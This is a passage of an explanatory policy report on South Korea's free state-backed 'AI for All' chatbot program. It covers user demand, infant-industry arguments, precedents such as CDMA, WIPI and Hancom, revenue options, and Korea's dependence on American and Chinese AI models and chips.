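The features that are supposed to make up for a weaker model therefore need a more reliable model than ordinary conversation does. Good engineering can help, since, as Yoo pointed out, agents running on the same model can achieve very different results depending on their memory, tools, permissions and how they recover from failure. A direct connection to Government24 is also less likely to fail than an agent navigating a website. So Korean services have their best chance with a limited set of common tasks that the operators and the government have prepared together.

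Heavy users have much less reason to switch. The average time people spend in the ChatGPT app has risen by almost half in a year, and many of them have built up conversations and habits there. People who pay for Claude have decided that the free alternatives aren't good enough, so another free service would have to be better than those, not just unlimited. The most promising group is people who use a free chatbot often enough to run into its limits but not enough to pay. For them, unlimited use could make up for a slightly weaker model.

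Most likely, AI for All will attract many occasional users and do well at official errands, while ChatGPT and Claude keep most of the long conversations and professional work. A surprisingly good launch version could change this, as could tighter limits or higher prices on foreign services.

President Lee doesn't seem to think free access will be enough. He told the cabinet on 1 December that people used to foreign AI would need some extra benefit to choose a Korean service. One of his suggestions was to give people points for studying with AI for All, which they could exchange for local currency, a kind of voucher for spending in their own area. Bae suggested a mileage scheme for people who share data from their use.

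Rewards like these could bring in people who would never have tried a Korean chatbot, and some might stay because they liked it. They could also attract people who ask pointless questions to collect points, which would use up GPU time and give developers poor data. Success would also be harder to recognise, since a student might use Adot All to earn points but still do homework with ChatGPT.

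## Can Korean developers live on state-backed demand?

Korean developers probably cannot live on state-backed demand for long. Guaranteed use can help them improve their models and win other customers, but it offers them little income, and the operators have yet to work out how to run free chatbots without public money. The economic case for the policy therefore depends on what happens after the support ends. South Korea has favoured domestic technology in this way before, with very mixed results.

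### The case for helping a young industry

Economists call the reasoning behind such policies the infant-industry argument. A new producer has high costs because it lacks experience, and it can't get experience because established rivals sell for less. If the state secures customers for a few years, the producer can learn, cut its costs and then compete unaided. John Stuart Mill accepted temporary protection on these grounds in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Charles Bastable, a later economist, added that the eventual gains must also outweigh the cost of the protection, so protecting an industry may not be worthwhile even if it becomes competitive.

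Suppose a Korean developer spends 1,500 won on a job that a foreign rival does for 1,000, and each doubling of the developer's total output cuts its unit cost by 20%. After two doublings, the job costs 960 won and the developer can compete. But the rival is learning too, and if its price has dropped to 800 won by then, the Korean developer needs a third doubling, to eight times its original total output.

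The 20% is realistic at least for memory chips, where Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found roughly that rate. They also found that companies learned from one another's production as much across borders as within a country. This weakens the infant-industry argument, because a government that pays for its own companies to learn also partly pays for their foreign rivals to learn.

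Engineers who run a chatbot learn to serve more people from each GPU, and they can see from users' conversations where the model fails. According to 안's account of the July tender briefing, operators may use conversations to improve their services if users consent or if the operators first remove identifying details. Outside developers such as Upstage and Motif Technologies will learn less, since the operators will probably keep most of the conversations to themselves.

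The evidence on whether such help works is mixed. Krueger and Tuncer (1982), in *An Empirical Test of the Infant Industry Argument*, found that Turkey's more protected industries did not raise their productivity faster than less protected ones. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, found that the industries favoured in South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of the 1970s grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the drive ended. Korean officials thus have a better precedent at home than most governments, although steelmakers and shipbuilders had paying customers from the start.

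### Competition and an end date

Protection can also make companies lazy, so the argument works only if they still have to compete and expect the help to stop. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, made both points in his July post. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes his warning that a state that connects the market can easily become one "that clings to specific companies". He wanted the state to stay open to newcomers and make companies compete on performance. He also wrote that the market would be tied to the state again if the state became the biggest customer.

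The ministry has planned for some competition between operators. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, said at the tender briefing that user numbers might ultimately decide which services were good, and that the ministry should consider replacing an operator with very few users after a yearly review. In September Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy bureau, said it would very likely redistribute the GPUs from March 2027 according to how much people used each service (Han and Shin, 2026, *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*). If so, the secret August ranking would matter for only a few months.

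At the same event, though, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the program would foster collaboration under a single brand "rather than inducing competition among consortia". The two statements are compatible if the operators share agents and connections to government systems but compete for users. It's less clear that the developers behind them will have to compete. The operator with the most users would get the GPUs, regardless of which model answered their questions. Motif would benefit from improving its model only if SK Telecom or KT noticed and sent it more work.

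Officials have given at least two end dates. According to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, Bae told the cabinet that the service would be free through 2028 and that private companies would lead it after that. In July, the ministry's plan included five years of infrastructure support, until about 2031, according to 김 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것*. Both dates could be right if the state kept supplying GPUs after the companies started charging. But the National Assembly approves the funding one year at a time, so it isn't bound by either date.

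A deadline also has to be believable. If 10 million people use the chatbots every day in 2028, few politicians will want to be responsible for a new monthly charge, and the operators know this. When Bae gave the 2028 date, President Lee Jae Myung himself said that people used to a free service might leave once they had to pay. He suggested keeping a basic level free for everyone and charging for better features. That could work as welfare policy, but someone would have to fund the basic level indefinitely.

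### Would a free chatbot take sales from Korean companies?

A free service can crowd out paid ones, which would defeat the program's purpose if the paid ones were Korean. In *If AI Is Given Away for Free, Who Will Build the Industry?*, columnist Lee Goo-soon (2026) worries that if everyone can use a chatbot from SK Telecom, KT or Kakao for free, customers may come to think that AI should cost nothing, and start-ups may stop trying to build something better and charge for it. Lee adds that start-ups without paying customers at home would struggle abroad, where investors weigh revenue against costs.

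This worry applies less to general chatbots, because people could already ask ChatGPT and Gemini ordinary questions for free before the program existed. Few Korean companies have much consumer revenue to lose, either.

The start-up Wrtn attracted users and large investments with a free AI service, but it will close that service on 1 January 2027 and concentrate on Crack, where people chat with AI characters (윤, 2026, *생성형 AI '뤼튼' 내년 1월 1일 서비스 종료*). The closure comes 17 days after the planned launch of AI for All, and the program may have made the decision easier. But Wrtn's app had fewer than 400,000 monthly users in September, and the company was already moving towards entertainment. More likely, Wrtn found that a free general chatbot is a poor business in Korea, which is not encouraging for the three companies about to launch one each.

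Other Korean AI companies are avoiding that market. 이 (2026) reported in *챗GPT와 정면승부 어렵다…K-AI 스타트업, 특화 시장서 돌파구* that start-ups were turning to specialised fields because it is hard to compete directly with ChatGPT. The article covers the strategies of companies including Saltlux, Konan Technology and Upstage. Dr. TalkTalk won't meet the needs of a law firm that wants a model to search its own contracts, confidentiality for those contracts, and a provider that takes responsibility for mistakes.

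Crowding out is a more serious danger for specialised consumer agents. A start-up selling an agent that books train tickets, for example, could soon face a free one inside the country's main messenger. The ministry allows operators to charge for specialised services if this doesn't harm the public interest, but Lee Goo-soon complained that the criteria were unclear. Someone deciding now whether to build a tax agent can't know whether AI for All will offer one free in a year. That uncertainty could put off investors even if the free agent never appears. Lee asked the government to specify clearly what it will give away and what companies can sell. This would cost almost nothing and could be done before the first agents arrive.

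### Should the state buy AI instead?

Ko Byoung-chul wants the government to be Korean AI companies' first customer, and would deal with crowding out by changing what the state pays for. Lee Goo-soon similarly wanted public institutions to buy Korean AI at fair market prices, as compensation for the free service.

There is some evidence that public contracts help companies grow. *Procuring Firm Growth* (Ferraz, Finan and Szerman, 2015) compared Brazilian companies that narrowly won government auctions with companies that narrowly lost. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a company's growth by 2.2 percentage points that quarter. The effect outlasted the contracts, partly because winners entered other markets. Most of those companies sold ordinary goods. A hospital may want more proof before it trusts an AI system, so having the government as a reference customer could matter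 even more for AI companies.

The 250 billion won proposed for AI for All in 2027 would pay for 2,500 contracts of 100 million won each. A school that paid for a Korean tutoring service could refuse to renew it, and the developer would learn that it had to improve. Under the quota, the operators can choose among several Korean models, but they must keep using Korean models even if the results disappoint them.

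Under Ko's approach, officials may buy a system to use up their budgets before the end of the year, and then hardly use it. A start-up can also become so good at winning public tenders that it never learns to sell to anyone else. And the 2,500 contracts wouldn't give the public a chatbot, so Ko's proposal could replace the program as industrial policy but not as a way to widen access.

Private companies are building AI for All, but that makes little difference to their competitors if customers pay nothing for it. The government could reduce the conflict by keeping the free chatbot basic and buying specialised services from the companies that make them. Next year's budget would move slightly in this direction. Han and Shin reported that 50 billion won, a fifth of the total, would go into a shared fund for connecting outside companies' agents to the three services and expanding them. If the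 ministry spent that money on fees for working agents rather than on development grants, the fund would closely resemble what Ko has in mind.

### Naver's refusal and the advantage of size

Naver decided not to apply, reportedly because the returns looked small, though the company itself said only that it would concentrate on its existing AI businesses. Naver could judge the terms better than most, so its decision should worry anyone who thinks guaranteed demand is valuable.

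But Naver had reasons that don't apply to others. It already reaches most Koreans and gives them free AI, so the program offered it few new users. Its newer models, built on Nvidia's, would probably not count towards the 50% minimum, so it would have had to hand at least half of its service to other developers. Nam also suggested that failing in another government AI project, after being eliminated from one in January, could have added to doubts about Naver's abilities. A company with a weaker position and a qualifying model might find the same offer attractive, as SK Telecom evidently did.

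Naver's absence may help the policy a little. The operators will have a strong Korean competitor that doesn't depend on the program, and the government will be able to compare them with Naver. If Naver's AI services grow faster without the subsidy, it will be hard to argue that the others needed it.

The winning companies are also large, and the ministry rejected all three smaller software firms that applied. In *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*, 남 (2026) reports that KT presented its bid as an alliance of leading Korean AI companies and Kakao stressed its work with proven partners. For most small firms, the way into the program is therefore through a large company that chooses its partners, designs the service and keeps the users.

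There are good reasons for choosing large operators. A start-up would have had to spend heavily on advertising to reach people who already use KakaoTalk every day, and a national service that crashed in its first week would have hurt every Korean developer. Besides the shared fund for agents, the ministry is to give each group 10 billion won directly for building its systems and working with other companies. This could pay for model licences, but nothing published so far requires operators to spend a set share on them.

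Some in the industry want firmer guarantees for small firms. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI company ThinkforBL, told 김 that a limited budget will always leave some companies out, but that the government should correct gaps caused by giving too much to a few. Ko suggested reserving some of the state's GPUs for small companies and university laboratories and publishing the allocation criteria early. These measures would help developers whether or not an operator chose their models, and would give operators more good Korean models to choose from later.

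### How could free chatbots pay for themselves?

The operators have ideas for making money but no settled plan. The present rules require the main functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent to be free and unlimited. Companies may run advertising or charge fees only on specialised services and advanced functions.

SK Telecom wants to cut costs first, by choosing a suitable model for each request and using small models where it can. Later it hopes to earn money from specialist services and business with partners, according to 윤 (2026), in *무료 AI에서 돈 버는 AI로…'모두의 AI' 사업성 시험대*. Kakao could charge commission on sales through its planned agent marketplace, and KT on sales through its links to shopping and property sites, but neither has announced a rate. By late October all three groups were still working out their revenue models. A month later, 최 and 윤 still listed building a business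 that could survive without state support as one of the program's unsolved problems.

Paid tiers are the most obvious option. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 for the Financial News, 24.7% said they would pay for advanced features of AI for All. When asked why the service interested them, 69.9% chose the fact that it was free. Fewer people will pay than say they will, because saying yes in a survey doesn't commit them to paying.

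The table shows how much subscribers would have to pay to replace the state's 250 billion won a year if the service had the 10 million daily users the ministry plans for.

| Share of daily users who pay | Monthly price needed (won) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8,300 |
| 10% | 20,800 |
| 5% | 41,700 |
| 2% | 104,200 |

At 8,300 won, the plan looks feasible. If one in ten users subscribed, each would have to pay about as much as the monthly credits in Seoul's student scheme, which buy access to ChatGPT and Claude. Few people would pay that for a service whose makers admit that foreign ones are better, unless it did something the others couldn't. The real prices would have to be higher, because the operators have their own costs and subscribers tend to use more computing time than free users. But running a model may get cheaper every year, and if the cost halved by 2029, every price in the table would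 halve too.

To earn 250 billion won a year from commissions at a hypothetical rate of 3%, the operators would have to arrange purchases worth 8.3 trillion won, or about 69,000 won a month for each daily user. Many Koreans spend much more than that online, but shops have little reason to pay commission on sales they would have made anyway. Commissions also give operators a reason to recommend whichever products pay the highest commission. A shopper comparing air conditioners might accept this from an ordinary price-comparison site but feel cheated by a service that carries the government's brand.

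The companies could also accept the loss. SK Telecom might keep Adot All free to keep subscribers on its phone network, and Kakao might keep its own chatbot free to keep people using KakaoTalk. This may be the most likely way for free chat to survive.

Running the chatbots at a loss would suit residents better than developers. An operator that treats free chat as a marketing expense will want to spend as little as possible on other companies' models. 윤 reported that the operators, model developers and specialist services had yet to agree on how to divide costs and revenue. If the quota ended along with the subsidy, outside developers would have to negotiate without the rule that now requires every operator to use another company's Korean model.

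### CDMA: a guaranteed market that produced exporters

The best precedent for the policy is South Korea's adoption of CDMA, a way for many mobile phones to share the same radio frequencies. The American company Qualcomm developed CDMA for mobile networks, and in 1991 a Korean state research institute agreed to work with the company on a commercial system. In 1993 the government made CDMA the country's only standard for digital mobile phones, although much of the world was choosing a European standard, GSM. In 1996 the company that is now SK Telecom opened one of the first commercial CDMA networks.

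Every Korean network then needed CDMA equipment, and Samsung, LG and Hyundai competed to make it. Motorola had led the Korean market for older analogue phones, but Samsung and LG soon overtook it and became large exporters. *Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (Lee and Lim, 2001) describes this as catching up by taking a new path instead of following the leaders. But Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm royalties on their phones and bought its chips. In 2016 Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm 1.03 trillion won over its patent licensing and chip sales.

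AI for All resembles CDMA in giving several Korean companies a home market to learn in, but most of the differences put AI for All at a disadvantage. CDMA users paid for their phones and calls, so guaranteed demand brought in revenue from the start, whereas AI for All is free to use. Korea also adopted CDMA before the technology had an established leader in phone manufacturing, whereas ChatGPT already has about 20 million Korean users. And a phone that worked on a Korean CDMA network could be adapted for an American one, while some of what the operators are building, such as a link to Korean government certificates, has no use abroad.

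### WIPI: a rule that isolated the market

WIPI was a common software platform for running games and other programs on mobile phones. Korean phone networks had used different platforms, so a game developer had to write several versions of the same game. From April 2005, the government required every new phone with mobile internet access to include WIPI. The United States had objected because the plan threatened Qualcomm's rival platform, and Korea agreed to let phones carry other platforms too. *The Political Economy of Standards Setting by Newcomers* (Lee and Oh, 2008) compares WIPI with a Chinese wireless standard that also met American opposition.

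The rule helped Korean developers, but foreign phone makers had little reason to adapt their products for one country. The government dropped it in April 2009, and the iPhone arrived that November, more than two years after its American launch. WIPI wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the phone companies also had reason to be wary of a device that could get online without their networks. Programs written for WIPI soon lost most of their market. Samsung recovered by making phones that ran Google's Android. Game companies such as Com2uS and Gamevil did well by writing for Apple's and Google's app stores, so the developers who prospered had left the protected platform.

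On paper, the domestic-model quota looks more like WIPI than like CDMA, because it requires Korean software where companies might have chosen something else. But WIPI applied to every new phone with internet access, while the quota applies to only three services. Users can still leave those services for ChatGPT, so the quota protects Korean developers much less than WIPI did. Developers can also see every day how they compare with ChatGPT, which makes a sudden shock like the iPhone's arrival unlikely.

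### Hancom: living on the public sector

The software company Hancom provides the best evidence on whether a Korean developer can live on state demand. Its word processor, Hangul, appeared in 1989 and handled Korean text better than foreign programs. Government offices adopted it widely and issued documents and forms in its file format, so a company applying for a permit often needed Hangul to fill in the form. Offices kept using it more out of habit than because of any single law.

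In 1998, Hancom was short of money and nearly accepted an investment from Microsoft on the condition that it stop developing its word processor, Hangul. A public campaign raised funds to save the program, and the company survived. Microsoft Word became common in Korean private companies, but public offices kept buying Hangul. Hancom has remained a viable business for decades, though it never became a major exporter of word processors. Because Hangul's format was closed, people using other software had trouble opening official documents. Hancom published the format's specification in 2010, and an open successor later became a national standard.

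Hancom's history is mildly encouraging for Korean AI developers because it shows that public demand can support one company for a long time, even against Microsoft. But Hancom sold licences, and AI for All doesn't require its operators to buy any. Hancom's users also had a reason to stay because of the files they had already written. Chatbot users can switch more easily, and an operator can replace the model without users noticing. Training a competitive foundation model also costs far more than updating a word processor, so a small, steady income from public offices might sustain a developer of specialised models but not one trying to match the best in the world.

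### How to tell whether it is working

Revenue from outside the state would be much better evidence that Korean developers are becoming independent than the number of people using AI for All, which can't show this. Suppose Upstage earned 10 billion won in a year: 3 billion from KT, paid out of KT's program support, 4 billion from public hospitals, and 3 billion from private banks and factories. Only the revenue from the banks and factories would suggest that Upstage could manage without state support. If that revenue grew each year while the rest stayed the same, the policy would be doing what Kim Yong-beom promised.

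Renewals would be more informative than first contracts. A bank may try a Korean model because the government has made it fashionable, but it will pay full price for a second year only if the model is useful. Exports are a harder test because foreign customers have no quota to meet and can choose any model, though a deal the government arranges at a summit would be weaker evidence than one a company wins in open competition.

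If operators kept sending work to Upstage, Motif and LG after the 30% rule ended, the ministry would also know that these outside developers could compete without it. Use above the minimum while the rule is in force would be weaker evidence, since an operator might be getting the models very cheaply. The ministry should therefore publish what operators pay as well as how many tokens each model produces.

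None of these figures would prove that the program caused the growth, because the same developers also receive GPUs for training and the whole AI market is expanding. It would help to compare these developers with Korean companies outside the program, including Naver. It would also help to record each developer's private and foreign sales before 15 December, because those sales will be much harder to reconstruct in 2029, when the operators may have to do without free GPUs.

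## How far would it reduce dependence on the United States and China?

AI for All would give South Korea a domestic fallback for everyday chatbot use, but it would hardly reduce the country's reliance on American chips or on the most advanced American models. Its effect on dependence on China is harder to judge, because few Koreans use Chinese chatbots and the Chinese models inside Korean products are mostly invisible.

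### Models: what the program adds

Korean companies could already train large models before AI for All began. The program adds a working service. A model stored on a disk is little use in an emergency until engineers have connected it to enough chips, given it a search tool and found out how it behaves when a million people use it at once. Doing this in the week after losing access to ChatGPT would be much harder than doing it now.

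The quota allows foreign models up to 20% of each service, but its bigger limitation is that it covers only the three services. The tender documents estimated that about 23 million Koreans use generative AI regularly, most of them through foreign services, The Next Web reported. Only 1.8 million pay, well below the rough estimates made earlier from other user figures. These paying users are probably the hardest to serve with a Korean substitute, since many must be paying because they need something better than a free chatbot.

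AI for All is also for residents, not companies, so a Korean bank that has built its customer service on an American model will depend on that model as much on 16 December as it did before.

### Data: Korean companies, unfinished rules

Conversations will probably stay on servers in Korea, because Korean companies run all three services and the state is supplying the chips. This is an inference, because the ministry and the operators have publicised the services' features and partners but not where conversations are stored.

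Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. They could therefore reach a conversation that Microsoft stored in Seoul, but normally not one on SK Telecom's own machines. KT sells a cloud service based on Microsoft's technology, so it would be useful to know which servers EeumCube uses.

Government records raise a slightly different problem because, when an agent fetches a certificate or a medical history, a copy may end up in the conversation history even though the original can stay where it is. Less than three weeks before the launch, the science ministry was still negotiating with other ministries over links to public data, and NIPA was still discussing privacy safeguards with the operators, according to 최 and 윤. Lee Goo-soon (2026) argued in *전국민 무료 '모두의 AI' 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야* that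 users should be able to check what they have allowed an assistant to see and which records it has actually used. That would be a sensible condition for every agent that handles official documents.

The rules on training now require consent or the removal of identifying details, but they will change soon after the launch. An amended privacy law will introduce an exception for AI development on 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (박, 2026). Under a draft decree of 23 November, companies that use the exception would have to appoint a responsible officer and destroy the data once they no longer need it. The exception covers personal data that has been neither anonymised nor pseudonymised (had names and similar details replaced with codes), according to *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려… 개인정보위, 개정 시행령 입법 예고* (박, 2026). Developers of high-risk technology would have to assess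 the dangers first. The exception could help Korean developers catch up, but it could also weaken one reason to trust a Korean chatbot more than a foreign one.

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, unless the user switches this off, and Google may use some Gemini conversations, as 최 (2026) explained in *"업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야"*. The same article covers an analysis by Cho Su-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, of businesses that give customers' data to an outside AI company. The AI company is a contractor if it only summarises or answers on the business's behalf, but it may need the customers' consent or another legal basis if it keeps the data to train its own model. By the same reasoning, Upstage would probably need permission from KT's users before it trained Solar on their questions, even though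 both companies are Korean.

The clearest gain is that Korean courts and regulators would have more direct power over the companies that hold the data. Data held by Korean companies can still be stolen. In 2025 hackers stole SIM card data belonging to about 23 million SK Telecom customers, and Korea's privacy regulator fined the company about 135 billion won.

### Hardware: more Nvidia chips

In the short run, AI for All makes Korea more dependent on American hardware. The state supplies Nvidia chips for the service, and the ministry plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for building models. The program has a quota for Korean models, but the published rules include none for Korean chips.

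The Korean chip designers in the operators' groups could eventually change this. KT said in August that it would use technology from Rebellions and the infrastructure companies Lablup and VESSL AI, with Rebellions' technology used throughout its service, as 안 and 정 reported. Rebellions was still taking part when 안 covered the KT group's meeting in October. KT didn't say how many chips it would use, though, and "technology" could mean anything from a small trial to a large share of the work.

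FuriosaAI, a member of Kakao's group, is well placed to supply chips for Kakao's service because LG AI Research approved its RNGD chip in 2025 for running EXAONE, one of the models Kakao plans to use. If Kakao ran EXAONE on RNGD, both the model and the chip design would be Korean, but the service would still depend on a foreign factory because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures RNGD. Samsung makes Rebellions' chips, which keeps more of the production in Korea, but Samsung's factories also rely on Dutch and American equipment.

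Running a chatbot is a better first use for these chips than training one. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks, and most developers do it with software written for Nvidia's products. Answering questions requires only enough chips to hold one copy of the model, and an operator can move one model to new chips without moving the others. A failed experiment would slow some answers, whereas a failure during training could ruin months of work.

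The state's support may unintentionally discourage such experiments. The government provides operators with Nvidia GPUs, but they would presumably have to pay for Korean chips themselves, as well as for the engineers to adapt their models to them. The ministry could offer the same help for either kind of chip, or set aside part of next year's 250 billion won for running Korean models on Korean hardware.

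The ministry's wider budget also favours Nvidia for now. It proposed 795.6 billion won in 2027 for three "megaprojects" on AI data centres, robots and other physical AI, and AI chips, up from 298.1 billion this year, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The Vera Rubin purchase would cost nearly five times as much as all three combined. President Lee hopes Korea will one day export a "full stack" of AI, as 최 reported on 1 December, but that would require Korean processors.

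### Can memory chips protect Korea?

Korea does have some bargaining power, because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply of the very fast memory that a GPU needs beside it. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project needs ordinary memory too. According to OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025), the two companies were aiming to produce 900,000 wafers a month for the project. Wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Haggard described Lee's plan to use this position in memory to make Korea an "irreplaceable node" in the AI supply chain.

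Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University's School of Cybersecurity, argued in June that replacing the leading models through the independent model project would be extremely difficult, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. He thought the project should aim to develop the Korean industry instead, and that Korea should use its strength in chips to become a trusted partner and keep its access to the best AI.

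Lim's strategy is realistic, but it works better as a general reason for Washington to stay on good terms with Korea than as a threat. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose enormous sales if Korea held back memory, and the government is funding its AI plans from the tax on those sales. The American company Micron could also supply part of the shortfall. A memory embargo would take weeks or months to hurt AI companies, whereas an American company can switch off a model the same day. Korea's chips didn't prevent the cut-off in June, when Samsung and SK Hynix were among the organisations that lost access.

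### What happened in June

In June, a US government order interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those working for the company in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

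Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was a security model for finding weaknesses in software, available only to vetted organisations. An ordinary Korean user of Claude could go back to an older model, and ChatGPT users saw no change. But security analysts at the Korean organisations that lost Mythos had no comparable replacement.

Accounts differ on the reason for the controls. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Korea Times cited a report by the news site Semafor that Washington feared a China-linked group had gained access to a model. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the controls followed a dispute over SK Telecom's access to Mythos, because American officials were worried about ties they alleged the company had to China. If that account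 is right, dependence on the United States and dependence on China aren't entirely separate, since a Korean company suspected of ties to China can lose access to American models.

The controls ended on 30 June only after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. These cases suggest that Washington is more likely to temporarily restrict the newest models than to cut off access to ChatGPT.

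AI for All offers little protection against that. Its chatbots can help someone whose ordinary assistant disappears, but not an analyst who needs the best available model to find a flaw before an attacker does. Korea would need a specialised security model for that work, and the ministry plans to develop one next year. Kim Seung-joo, another Korea University professor, called for urgent research on using sovereign AI to improve security, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

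### If American companies had to stop serving Korea

The program would be much more useful in a broader disruption to American AI services, for example if in March 2027 American AI companies sharply raised their prices, kept their newest models in the United States, or were ordered to stop serving Korea.

| Service or supply | Higher prices | Newest models withheld | Order to stop serving Korea |
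|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | continue at a higher price | continue with older models | stop |
| Closed American models inside AI for All | operators pay more or replace them | continue with older models | stop |
| Korean models on GPUs in Korean hands | continue | continue | continue |
| Korean models on an American company's cloud | may cost more | continue | may stop until the operator moves them |
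| Open-weight models already downloaded | continue | continue | continue, perhaps without new versions |
| New Nvidia GPUs | unaffected unless Nvidia also raises prices | unaffected | stop if the order covers chips |

AI for All would help most easily against a price rise. If a free Korean chatbot is good enough for recipes and letters, OpenAI can't charge much for those tasks without losing customers. This works even if most people never switch, because the option to leave limits what a company can charge. The effect is weaker for someone who pays to use Claude for writing software.

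After a complete stop, the Korean models should keep working. An operator that had used an American model for difficult questions would have to send them to a Korean one and accept more mistakes. SK Telecom's telephone service would have an advantage because callers don't need Apple's or Google's app stores, which an order might also cover.

The main problem would be capacity. The ministry estimates that each GPU can serve 5,000 daily users, so the 512 chips available at launch could serve about 2.6 million people, or 11% of the 23 million regular users. The 2,000 chips planned for 2027 could serve 10 million, still fewer than half. The government could borrow the 3,000 GPUs that the three finalists in the independent model project use, but the companies would have to interrupt the development of their next models. If those chips performed as well as B200s, adding them to the 512 would raise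 capacity to about 17.6 million people.

The operators would therefore have to ration use or give shorter answers from smaller models, and they would probably end "unlimited" chat first. But not everyone uses AI every day, and a limited service would be far better than none.

Businesses would find it harder to switch. A company whose product calls an American model would have to connect the product to a Korean model, test it again and perhaps change how it works. AI for All doesn't reserve capacity for these companies. Bae could make the fallback more credible by publishing a plan for such a case that lists the hospitals and public offices that would get GPU time first.

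A long interruption would also gradually reduce the service's capacity. The GPUs would keep running, but some would fail each year, and the operators couldn't buy Nvidia replacements if the order covered chips. Even a modest number of Korean chips in daily use would then be valuable, because engineers would already know how to run the models on them.

### China: dependence through open models

A break with China, by contrast, would affect developers more than the public. Few people would notice if a Chinese chatbot disappeared, but some developers build on Chinese open-weight models.

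The size of this dependence is hard to measure because a developer can download a model and put it inside a product without telling customers. The best public evidence comes from individual cases. SK Telecom built A.X 4.0 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the encoder that led to Naver's elimination from the independent model project also came from the Qwen family. Both companies were among the five that the government first chose for that project, so smaller firms with less money for training probably use Chinese components too, though two cases aren't enough to estimate how many.

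Both companies have since moved away from Qwen, a Chinese model. SK Telecom now has A.X K2, its entry in the independent model project, while Naver has switched to building on an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron.

The quota gives developers a reason to follow SK Telecom, though it may allow some Korean adaptations of Chinese models. AI for All therefore discourages but does not end dependence on Chinese models within the program, and it has no direct effect on products outside it.

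China's government can't recall weights that Korean firms have already downloaded. A Korean company could keep using the version it has, fix some of its faults and train it on newer information. But the next good version might never come out. Lee Jin-won, chief technology officer of the Korean chip firm HyperAccel, told The Asia Business Daily that some Chinese models already restrict foreign use. According to Herald Business, China also introduced rules on 1 July that forbid companies to transfer restricted technology or data abroad through investments without approval. The rules don't ban publishing open models, but they fit a wider effort to keep valuable technology in China. Chinese officials had earlier blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore.

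A Korean company would therefore have months or years to adjust to a Chinese restriction, whereas the June order took effect within hours. But a company that only adapts each new Qwen model may gradually lose the ability to train its own, and might not notice until the releases stop.

### Would partnerships do as well?

In an October 2025 paper that it calls an economic blueprint, OpenAI recommends that Korea follow a "dual-track strategy" of developing its own models while quickly adopting the best foreign ones. Korea would keep its own technology in areas tied to national security and form partnerships elsewhere, starting with a few fields such as healthcare, education and help for small businesses. OpenAI accepts that overdependence is a risk, but argues that Korean firms would learn from their partners how to run data centres, test models and introduce them safely.

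OpenAI has an interest in this advice because it would be one of the partners, but the argument still has merit. Samsung and Hyundai compete with companies that can use any model they like, and a weaker AI could hurt them more than the occasional interruption. A small exporter that needs help with customs forms may care more about filling them in correctly than about who trained the model.

Korea already follows much of this strategy. It places no general limit on the use of ChatGPT, and the science ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 to explore data centres outside the Seoul area. Five days after the June cut-off, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum on AI safety with the ministry that runs AI for All, according to Anthropic (2026). The memorandum suggests that the ministry is not trying to do without American AI.

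The main disagreement is about which services Korea should be able to run on its own. OpenAI's list of services for partnership includes an assistant for small firms' tax and regulatory questions, which is close to the tax advice planned for the public AI services. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI Research Institute, told Herald Business that Korea should use American, Chinese and European models but must ultimately have its own for national infrastructure and defence. His position is closer to OpenAI's than to the policy of AI for All, which requires Korean models for recipes and weather forecasts.

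One reply is that everyday use supports strategic use. Engineers who learn to serve millions of chatbot users can later run a model for the army or the power grid, and a developer with a large public service may find it easier to keep good staff. This is plausible, but if the program's main purpose were to prepare for a security emergency, a public chatbot would be a roundabout way to do it.

A stronger reply is that a foreign partner can't guarantee access that its government may forbid. OpenAI published its blueprint eight months before the US controls on Anthropic's models. When OpenAI then had to limit GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't "quite" what the company thought was best. He evidently wanted to release the model more widely, but customers still had to wait for it. A data centre in Korea wouldn't fully solve this problem if an American company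 controlled the models it ran.

Earlier information would at least make US restrictions less of a surprise. Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that officials from several countries' AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before similar actions. Korea could pursue such an arrangement alongside its own models at almost no cost.

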